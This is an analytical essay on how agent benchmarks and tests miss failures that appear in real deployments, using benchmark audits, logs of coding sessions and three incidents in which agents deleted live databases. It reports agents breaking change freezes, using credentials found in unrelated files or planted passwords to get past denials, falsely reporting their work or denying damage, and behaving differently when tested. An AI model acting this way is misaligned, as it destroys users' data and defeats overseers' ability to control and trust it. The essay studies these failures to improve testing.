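Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained one reason tests miss failures that appear in real work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. The operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that seldom goes wrong, and operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill they need to take over. Better automation gives them less practice, so the most reliable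 systems may need the most investment in training. A test of the controller alone could not have shown this, because the operators lose their skill over months or years of working with it.

Bainbridge was reasoning from existing research, and some of the evidence for her view comes from laboratories. Kahneman and Klein cite experiments on "automation bias", in which people became more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm was in charge. Laboratory experiments can therefore reveal this problem if they include a person.

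A mode error happens when someone gives a machine an instruction that would be correct in one mode while the machine is in another. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg descended much too steeply and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. French investigators were not certain of the cause, but one likely explanation was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The autopilot could carry out either instruction correctly, so testing whether it obeyed its settings would not have revealed the danger.

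Pilots also reported "automation surprises", when the aircraft did something they hadn't expected, sometimes because the automation had changed mode without a direct instruction from them. Nadine Sarter and Woods collected such cases from pilot surveys, incident reports and training sessions, and used them to design a simulated flight for a study of airline pilots published in 1994. The pilots could operate the flight management computer in standard situations, but events planted in the flight exposed gaps in their understanding that could matter in an unusual situation with little time. A test of the computer alone can't measure surprise, because surprise depends on what the pilot expects the computer to do.

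Written procedures can also mislead testers. Ergonomists distinguish work as managers imagine it from work as people do it. The fire chief's unwritten protocol and a rescue in the fireground study are both examples of the second. In the rescue, a driver was unconscious in a crashed car whose doors wouldn't open, and standard procedure was to cut the car apart with the hydraulic "jaws of life". The commander noticed that the roof supports had already been severed. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, went through the plan again in his mind, and then carried it out successfully.

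A tester who took the manual as the definition of correct work would mark the commander down for this. With agents, the opposite mistake of passing bad work is probably more common. If everyone in the payroll office knows not to touch employee records before a pay run, the manual may never mention the rule, and an agent that breaks it would pass a test based on the manual. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the rule is missing from the tester's idea of the job.

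### When experience deserves trust

The fireground interviews have several weaknesses as evidence. The sample was small, at 26 officers, and they already knew how the incidents had turned out when they described them. A few of the incidents were more than five years old. Nobody formally checked whether two coders would classify a decision the same way, and the paper gives the number of compared options as 18 in one place and 16 in another.

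The lack of a comparison condition is a bigger problem. The interviewers studied how officers decided but did not assess whether they decided correctly. Their data therefore can't show that recognition worked better than comparing options would have, or that good commanders rely on it more than poor ones do. Brown and colleagues say that researchers who use these methods should not judge whether an expert's choice was valid, and that the methods are unlikely to suit anyone who wants generalisable results or a quantitative comparison of two groups. This limits their use in studying agents, where people usually want to know whether an approval was a mistake.

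Daniel Kahneman came from the opposite tradition, which uses experiments to find where intuition fails. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained confident. He and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas or other mechanical rules. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65.

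The two men expected to disagree when they began writing together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and commanders see many fires. But the two men think nobody, however experienced, can reliably forecast politics decades ahead. An environment can be regular enough even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where players can develop real skill even though a good bet often loses.

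Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because a mistaken intuition feels much like a sound one. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

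People who supervise agents only partly meet the two conditions. They get some good cues, such as failing tests and error messages. But a silent failure produces no error message, and the agent's false report of success may read like a true one. Patterns in an agent's behavior also don't last, because companies replace the underlying model or change its harness several times a year. A supervisor who has learned that one version always requests confirmation before editing a database could be wrong about the next.

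Feedback depends on the task. A developer who runs the tests after a code change knows within minutes whether they pass, and over the years she may learn to spot bad code quickly. She learns much less from approving commands. Suppose she approves 50 a day and one in 1,000 does serious damage. She would approve a harmful one about once every 20 working days, and every other approval would seem to confirm that approving quickly is safe. When the damage is discovered, someone else may have to deal with it, as happened with the missing salaries.

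Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional is skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, and they think this is normal. The payroll developer could judge the two-line patch very well and the database edit poorly, yet feel equally confident about both. Her approval in the session log would therefore be weak evidence that the edit was safe even if she had been looking at the screen.

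## How a scored test loses failures

A failure like the missing salaries can lower an agent's score only if five conditions are met. The task has to be one in which the failure can happen, and the instructions have to allow it. The test environment has to run until the damage appears, and the grader has to check what went wrong. Finally, the result has to stay visible after scores are averaged. A benchmark built like SWE-bench could miss the payroll failure at any of these steps.

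### Choosing the tasks

A benchmark can only record failures on tasks that someone has written for it. SWE-bench, for example, consists of accepted pull requests with tests. A collection like that could have included the username fix, but not the edit to the eleven live records, which left behind no pull request and no test.

Whole occupations are missing from benchmarks in much the same way. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They described that market using O\*NET, a government database covering 1,016 occupations, and official figures on employment and pay. Because many of the larger benchmarks repeat similar tasks, the researchers sampled 10,288 tasks and had a language model match each one to kinds of work and to skills. Two people checked 90 of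 these matches, and agreement was about 90%.

Benchmark tasks were concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management work made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. Benchmarks with more tasks don't necessarily cover more kinds of work. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and covers 13% of the job categories, while GDPval, a benchmark of general office work, has 220 tasks and covers 48%.

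Wang and colleagues attribute this to designers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. That preference leaves out some professions, and it also removes the work in which people have the most trouble telling whether an agent has failed.

Employment is a questionable guide to what benchmarks should cover, though. To estimate how often agents fail, a researcher would want a sample of the jobs people give to agents, and programmers probably give them far more than lawyers do. The comparison identifies little-tested work, but it doesn't show that agents do worse at it. Matching benchmarks to the labour market wouldn't have caught the payroll failure either, because it happened in programming, the occupation that benchmarks cover best.

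### Writing complete instructions

For a test to be fair, the agent must be told what the grader will require or be able to work it out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit that estimated about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, were broken. One of the main faults was that prompts omitted requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

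The audit traces such faults to the source material, where developers had often settled the details of a change in long exchanges that the task didn't include. A missing requirement is a defect to repair in a benchmark, but it is normal at work, where part of the agent's job is to notice the gap and ask about it.

Some designers spell out the whole task in the prompt, so an agent that never asks questions is at no disadvantage. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) includes an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent has to write a faster version of one part of NetworkX, a Python library. The prompt lists the features the agent can ignore, describes both hidden checks and gives the pass mark, a speed-up of at least 5,000 times.

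Benchmark prompts are also written as if there is always something to do. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human fix before the agent started, and then gave the agent the original bug report. A careful developer would try to reproduce the bug, see that it was gone and submit nothing. Mehta ran four models 50 times each, and all of them edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting nothing in 40% of its runs.

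The ordinary SWE-bench can't reveal this habit, because every task in it contains a real bug. The bug report may have prompted the agents to change something, and some of their edits may have been harmless. But agents can face the same situation in real work, when a developer forwards a complaint that a colleague has already resolved.

The payroll failure depended on a conflict between two instructions, the rule about Friday and the later request to clean up the usernames. A designer who noticed that conflict while reviewing a task would probably reword the prompt to remove it.

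### Resetting the environment

Each SWE-bench attempt starts in a clean container that is never reused, so agents' results are comparable. Otherwise, one agent could break its copy of Django and the next would inherit the damage.

A scored test can catch a failure only if it becomes visible before the run ends. The payroll edit did no visible harm on Wednesday or Thursday, so a test that stopped before the pay run would miss the problem, even if its designer had copied the whole company database into a container.

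Isolating agents also makes a benchmark more likely to exclude work that depends on an outside system. Epoch AI runs its agents without a network connection, and a common reason for excluding a task is that its tests need one.

Some effects appear only when one piece of work builds on another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026), a position paper led by an IBM researcher, draws on fourteen studies that used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. One study compared two agent designs. In the first, an agent planned a job and then carried out the plan. In the second, a supervising agent passed parts of the job to specialists. The two designs scored about the same on single requests. When the user made follow-up requests, response times on the second to fifth turns differed by a factor of 4.2 because the designs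 reused earlier work differently.

That is a difference in speed, not correctness, so it is only indirect evidence about delayed damage. Delayed damage is hard to measure because a benchmark has to run long enough for the damage to appear.

Errors can also build up across a long job. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, found that success on separate sub-tasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole job. This is partly because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a job needs 20 correct steps, the agent completes about 36% of such jobs (0.95²⁰). On a test that restored the correct state after each step, the same agent would score 95%.

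### What the grader checks

SWE-bench's grader runs tests on the final code. It doesn't check whether another programmer could maintain that code, whether the agent changed something the tests don't cover, or whether the agent's report to the user was true. It can also miss the fault the agent was supposed to fix. For 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's human reviewers most often complained that the tests were too limited to catch an incomplete fix.

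In its March 2026 study, METR compared the automated grader's decisions with those of project maintainers, whose approval a patch would need to be merged. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from people.

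The human patches served as a control. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, even though all had already passed review once. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. It also counted any patch that failed the automated grader as a rejection.

On this adjusted scale, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points, so roughly a third of that larger gap came from reviewers being stricter or less consistent than the original ones.

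The maintainers rejected some patches because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the grader wasn't meant to check. They rejected others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported bug, which the grader was supposed to catch. The grader seems to have rarely failed valid patches. Maintainers reviewed patches it had failed for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them.

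METR notes that the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the style complaints, so the study doesn't establish a limit on what the agents could do. The reviewers worked without the automated checks that these projects usually run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The agents are also old by now, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it looked only at the leading model at each date.

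More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, although it measures something else. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A human reviewer counts different consequences than a test suite does, but still judges only what is on the screen. The colleague at the payroll company, like METR's maintainers, could judge only the patch, and nothing in it showed the database edit.

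### Averaging the results

In Mehta's main experiment, four models each attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times. GPT-5 fixed the bug in 44% of its 250 runs.

An agent could reach a 44% success rate by having a 44% chance on every task, or by nearly always fixing some bugs and never fixing others. The first kind of agent would fail all five attempts at a task with probability 0.56⁵, or about 5.5%, which means roughly 3 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 was much closer to the second kind, because it failed all five attempts on 19 tasks, and it submitted a patch every time.

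Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" for when an agent submits a patch on all five runs of a task and none of the patches passes. Llama 4 Maverick failed this way on 33 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4.

The difference matters to anyone who plans to rerun an agent when it fails. Five attempts by the first kind of agent would produce at least one correct patch about 94% of the time, whereas five attempts by GPT-5 did so 62% of the time. A user at work would also lack the hidden tests that identify the correct patch.

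An average score counts a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 50% of the bugs and submitted a patch in 70% of its runs, so it produced about 20 wrong patches per 100 runs. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and produced 56 wrong ones per 100. Their scores are only six points apart, but GPT-5 produced almost three times as many wrong patches, which a company would have to find and undo.

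SWE-bench's tests caught all of these failures. Mehta criticizes companies, which seldom have a reliable test for each fix and so tend to monitor whether the agent finished. Mehta also criticizes leaderboards that run each task once.

Mehta's explanation for the pattern is less well supported. Mehta argues that agents settle on one misreading of a task and repeat it, and cites as evidence that wrong patches for the same task resemble each other far more than patches for different tasks do. But two attempts at the same bug will usually touch the same lines, whether or not they are right. GPT-5's wrong patches also don't seem to be unusually alike. Its silent failures scored 0.27 on textual similarity, while its patches in general scored 0.29 across repeated runs of a task.

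All four models failed the same eight tasks on every run. Mehta suggests that the obvious reading of these issues points to the wrong fix. But some of the tasks may be broken instead, since OpenAI found many faults when it audited the problems in this benchmark that its own model often failed.

### Whether the ranking carries over

An average score might rank agents correctly even if it hides how they fail. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across eight agent benchmarks, rankings held up better than absolute scores when the evaluation changed. It calls benchmark tasks a convenience sample and concludes that ranking agents is easier to defend than estimating what they can do.

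*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on AssetOpsBench, with 149 registered teams and two tracks. Teams could change how an agent planned its work in the planning track, and how it carried out a given plan in the execution track. A public leaderboard showed scores on 11 scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving new types of equipment.

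| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Spearman correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

On the planning track, the average score fell by 11 points, though the teams' ranking partly held. On the execution track, the average barely changed but the ranking did not hold, so neither a stable average nor a stable ranking guarantees the other.

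*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses these results to argue for judging agents by predictive validity, the correlation between their ranks on the tested tasks and their ranks on new ones. It proposes a threshold of 0.85. If most tests showed a higher correlation, the paper's concern would be moot. Predictive validity is close to Brunswik's idea of a cue's ecological validity, and it is sensible to measure.

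But the evidence is thin. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues state at the outset that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would observe in deployment, and later call the execution result "suggestive only". The later description is more accurate, because with 13 teams, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The public leader's fall from 73% to 45% was a difference of three scenarios, from 8 to 5.

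The contest's design also made a low correlation likely. All the teams used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B, so there may have been few real differences to rank. The organisers took each team's best public result, which favours lucky runs. The hidden scenarios were another benchmark, not a working plant, so even a perfect correlation would have been weak evidence about performance in deployment.

The organisers meant a text-similarity measure to supply 10% of each track's score, but they left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it hardly counted. On the right scale, the first- and second-place teams would have swapped places. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scaling and track weights, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

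### Failures too rare to appear

A benchmark could handle all five steps well and still miss a failure because it has too few runs. Suppose an agent destroys data in 1 of 10,000 sessions, and a tester runs it 500 times under conditions where that can happen. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The tester has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures, and she would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

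A clean result does put a limit on the failure rate. To find it, take the highest rate p at which n runs would still produce no failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 500 runs without a destructive action, a tester can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the rate of such runs is below about 0.6%, or one in 167. At that upper limit, a company with 10,000 sessions a month could still expect up to 60 destructive sessions a month.

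Repeating the same tasks helps less than it appears to. In Mehta's data, the five runs of a task usually all passed or all failed. If a rare failure depends on the task in the same way, 100 tasks run five times each give little more information than 100 independent runs, and the limit rises to nearly 3%.

The limit also applies only to situations like those tested and to failures the grader would recognise. Running an agent many times in a container with no live database will never reveal whether it would damage one. Some models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested.

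### What better tests can repair

Benchmark designers know about most of these problems and have tried to fix them. The table shows four common remedies and which of the five losses each one addresses.

| Remedy | Task choice | Complete instructions | Reset | Limited grader | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the session logs | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Check the final state of the database | No | No | No | Partly | No |
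| Repeat each run | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Grade on whether a maintainer would merge | Slightly | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an agent evaluation without reading its session logs. Their examples include customer-service agents that charged or refunded customers more than twice the right amount. Better benchmarks would not remove the need to read logs, they argue, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also argue that checking outcomes is not enough, because a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a dangerous route that succeeded once may cause harm next time.

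The third objection is that logs can run to a million tokens, so other AI models end up reading them, which adds errors and costs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specified behaviour in a log is easier than doing the job, and they recommend checking a sample of the model's labels against those of human readers. This is a good answer for known failures but a weaker one for unknown failures, because someone has to specify the behaviour first.

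They also slightly overstate the need for log analysis. For example, they credit it with the finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing SWE-bench solutions, but METR's maintainers found that by reading patches, without the logs.

In the payroll case, someone reading the log could find the rule about Friday and the later database command in the same session, and would have good reason to flag the command. The log would contain nothing about the meeting or the unpaid salaries.

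A grader can compare the database at the end of a run with the state that correct actions would have left. τ-Bench works this way, so its designers could include tasks such as changing a booking. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues describe a stricter version in Gaia2, another agent benchmark. Gaia2's checker compares the agent's actions, including their order and timing, with a human-written plan, and its verdicts closely matched human judgements of 450 runs.

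Someone still has to decide what the correct state is. Of the 25 faulty airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-Bench, eight had errors in the database or the grading, and nine had expected answers that were inconsistent with the airline's policy. The correct state would be even harder to get right in the payroll example, because a designer who thought like the developer would define it as eleven usernames without line breaks, and the agent would pass.

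**Repeated runs** show whether a failure was bad luck or recurs every time, as Mehta's five attempts did, but averaging all the runs hides that difference. Repeating the same tasks also doesn't test the agent in new situations.

FrontierCode tries to build maintainers' standards into an automated grader. Maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). An attempt scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion serious enough that failing it would stop a merge. Otherwise, it gets a weighted share of the available points.

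The grader checks more than whether the code works. It can fail a patch that touches unrelated files. It also runs the agent's new tests on the broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes has not detected the bug. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

One task asked for a single new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. Users would have seen the right text, so a test of the program's output would not have found the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, those lines would still go to the old place, so the maintainer had made this a reason to block the change.

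Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. It also tries to recover some of what complete instructions remove. A prompt may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and the grader expects the agent to fix both. These are the scores that Cognition published for eight models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall in points | FrontierCode 2.0 |
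|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The scores of all eight models in the table fell by 9 to 27 points between the two versions. As is usual, the models' order was more stable than their scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between the versions. The exception is SWE-2, which dropped from third place to sixth.

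A score of 45.5% includes points for quality, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. The benchmark's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the originals. METR's study suggests that a human control would help, because its maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that people had already merged.

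FrontierCode would probably catch a username patch that fixed the sign-up form and left the same bug in another form. But its grader would receive only the code, so the eleven live records could not affect the score.

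## Which failures arise in real workflows

A designer could give FrontierCode's grader a copy of the payroll company's database, but she would first have to learn that the payroll program finds people by their exact username. No copy of anything would tell her whether the developer had read the four commands before approving them. Two questions separate gaps like these:

1. Could someone have written the trigger into a test before seeing the failure happen?
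2. Does the failure show in the agent's output and the test environment, or only in what people do later?

| Could someone have written the trigger? | Where the failure shows | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Output or test environment | Testable now |
| No | Output or test environment | Needs the field for discovery, testable afterwards |
| Yes or no | Only in what people do later | Needs the field for every measurement |

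Almost any trigger looks obvious after an accident, which makes it hard to judge whether it was foreseeable. If the description is vague enough ("the agent deletes something important"), someone will always have foreseen it. A fair rule is to count a trigger as foreseeable only if people who knew the work could have described it beforehand in enough detail to build a test for it.

The classes concern whether a test can reveal a failure at all. How often that failure occurs in real work also depends on what people ask agents to do, which only data from actual use can show.

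### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues give the fullest count of what goes wrong in ordinary use, based on 20,574 coding sessions. Developers had saved 14,789 of these as files with SpecStory, a tool that records chats with coding agents, and put them in public GitHub projects between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 were the volunteered logs in SWE-chat.

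The researchers looked for breakdowns, defined as moments when a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. It produced 29,896 records, each with quotations from the log.

Many of these records were wrong. The researchers inspected 100 and found that some described things the developer hadn't minded, while others faulted agents for omitting work that might have been done outside the log. They had the model check every record against its evidence, which left 16,118 records. Two people then reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 sessions to look for missed breakdowns and rated the coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average.

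The table shows the seven forms the breakdowns took. Some breakdowns have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%. "Editor" means an agent inside a code editor, such as Cursor, and "command line" means one the developer runs from a terminal, such as Claude Code.

| Form | All | Editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
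| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | Built endless scrolling when asked to "paginate" |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | Declared 10 of 10 tasks complete, although a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Blamed an old cache for errors in current files |
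| Exceeded the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | Used the syntax of a different command shell |

In 90.5% of breakdowns, the developer lost only time or trust, and in 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 breakdowns involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent kept changing the project's instructions for Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. According to the developer, the changes destroyed existing user data, and the agent's next plan would have deleted the user accounts again.

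The figure of 11 is uncertain because GPT-5.4 also assigned the severity labels, and it agreed with the human experts on only 64 of 100 sampled records. The experts agreed with each other on 71. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 sessions, fewer than 2% of breakdowns still involved damage that was hard to reverse. That result is reassuring but much less precise.

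Only 9.3% of breakdowns had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers who keep watching. That may be true, but these percentages are weak evidence for it, because the study counts a breakdown only when a developer objects. A mistake that the agent repairs before anyone complains would usually not appear in the data.

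Editor sessions had 0.132 breakdowns per turn and command-line sessions had 0.051. Command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes, but their users also tend to hand over larger jobs and so may have seen fewer of the mistakes. Damage caused by command-line agents reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% in editors. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so these differences can't be attributed to the type of interface alone. The higher share of broken constraints persists when the comparison uses only SpecStory's sessions.

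Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of breakdowns per user message fell. Broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining breakdowns, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. This suggests that agents improved faster at writing code than at following instructions, though not that they broke more rules than before. Tang and colleagues think training may be the reason, since it is easier to reward code that passes its tests than to reward an honest report.

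Breakdowns also tended to recur within a project. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session in the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. Some projects are probably harder for agents than others, and some developers complain more readily.

The study's main limitation is that it counts a failure only when the developer objects, so the payroll session would count as having none. It also misses small bugs that developers quietly fix in the editor, whereas a developer is likely to object when the agent breaks a rule they set. Broken constraints therefore make up 38% of complaints, but their share of all failures could be quite different. False reports are probably undercounted the most, since a developer who believes one has no reason to object. The logs also come from people who share their work publicly, so they contain little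 from inside companies.

Even with perfect coverage, the study would not show that these failures occur only in real work. Testers could have written tests that trigger most of the seven forms without reading any logs. Agents already produce faulty code, wrong diagnoses and malformed commands on ordinary benchmarks. A designer can also add a constraint to a prompt and check the files or command history for violations.

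A grader can also compare an agent's report with what the agent did. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) made this comparison for small open models working on databases that contained hazards. In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent did damage, it gave no usable report, usually because it had run out of turns. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damaging change.

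Benchmarks can now test for misread intent too, though this failure is harder to classify. "Paginate" has no correct reading until the developer reveals what she wanted, which she may do only through her later actions. But a benchmark designer can write the intention down in advance and hide it from the agent, as SWE-INTERACT did with its simulated user. Designers would have more trouble inventing everything that real developers leave unsaid. In 44% of the misreadings that Tang and colleagues found, the request had left out something that mattered.

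### Three deleted databases

The sessions contain very few disasters. Three well-documented ones happened elsewhere, and in each an agent deleted a company's live data.

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

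The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that the agent had already been inventing data and giving Lemkin false reports about its tests. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again within days. It could reach the live database because Replit didn't separate that database from the development one. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would separate the two databases automatically.

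The second deletion, described in Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, happened on the evening of 26 February 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He already used Terraform to run DataTalks.Club, a platform that held two and a half years of students' coursework.

1. Grigorev added the new website to the existing Terraform setup, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two apart.
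2. He had recently changed computers and had left behind the state file, in which Terraform records what it has built. Terraform therefore treated everything as missing and began to create it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare.
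4. The agent unpacked the old file, which replaced the current one. This file listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the job with AWS's own commands and would run Terraform's "destroy" command instead, since Terraform had created the duplicates. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run.

Terraform deleted everything listed in the file, including the database, the network and the automatic backups. Grigorev paid for faster support, and AWS's staff found a backup that he couldn't see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The agent had the same access as his AWS login, which didn't extend to that backup.

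The third company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in April 2026 he was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging, the practice copy of the system. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, to do this, and it found one in an unrelated file.

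Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed its holder to delete live data. One command removed the volume with the live database and the backups stored on it. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

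Railway later recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that people who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made by programs. It also keeps disaster backups at another site, where the agent couldn't reach them.

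Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Both accounts agree that the customer did not know what he had left in the file, which is the point that matters for testing.

Lemkin and Crane both published confessions from their agents. A model writes a confession when asked to explain itself, and that confession is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The record of what the agent could access is better. Kaya and colleagues, who summarise all three cases, point out that in each one the instructions failed to stop the agent and the data survived because of a layer the agent couldn't access.

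Testers can now check for failures like the Replit deletion. Software companies routinely freeze changes, so a tester could have told an agent to change nothing, given it a working database, and compared the contents before and after. Kaya and colleagues include a task much like this.

The other two failures had to be discovered in real use, although this classification is open to dispute because the individual risks were known: people had warned for years about overpowered tokens, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Grigorev's own agent had advised against combining the two setups. But a test would have had to combine the risks, and the people closest to each system hadn't seen the combination. Crane couldn't have written a test for a power he didn't know the token had. He reports that Railway's chief executive replied to the news with "That 1000%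 shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Whatever those evals covered, they hadn't prevented the deletion.

Test designers can know what conditions produce a failure and still misjudge which task will trigger it, as Kaya and colleagues did. They planted an administrator's password in a database and wrote a task to see whether agents would find and use it. No agent found it in 288 trials of that task, though in 127 of them agents tried to guess an administrator's login and the database rejected the attempt. Yet agents found and used the planted password in 24 of the 4,032 main trials with restricted permissions, mostly after the database had denied them something. The models were small, so these rates are weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.6.

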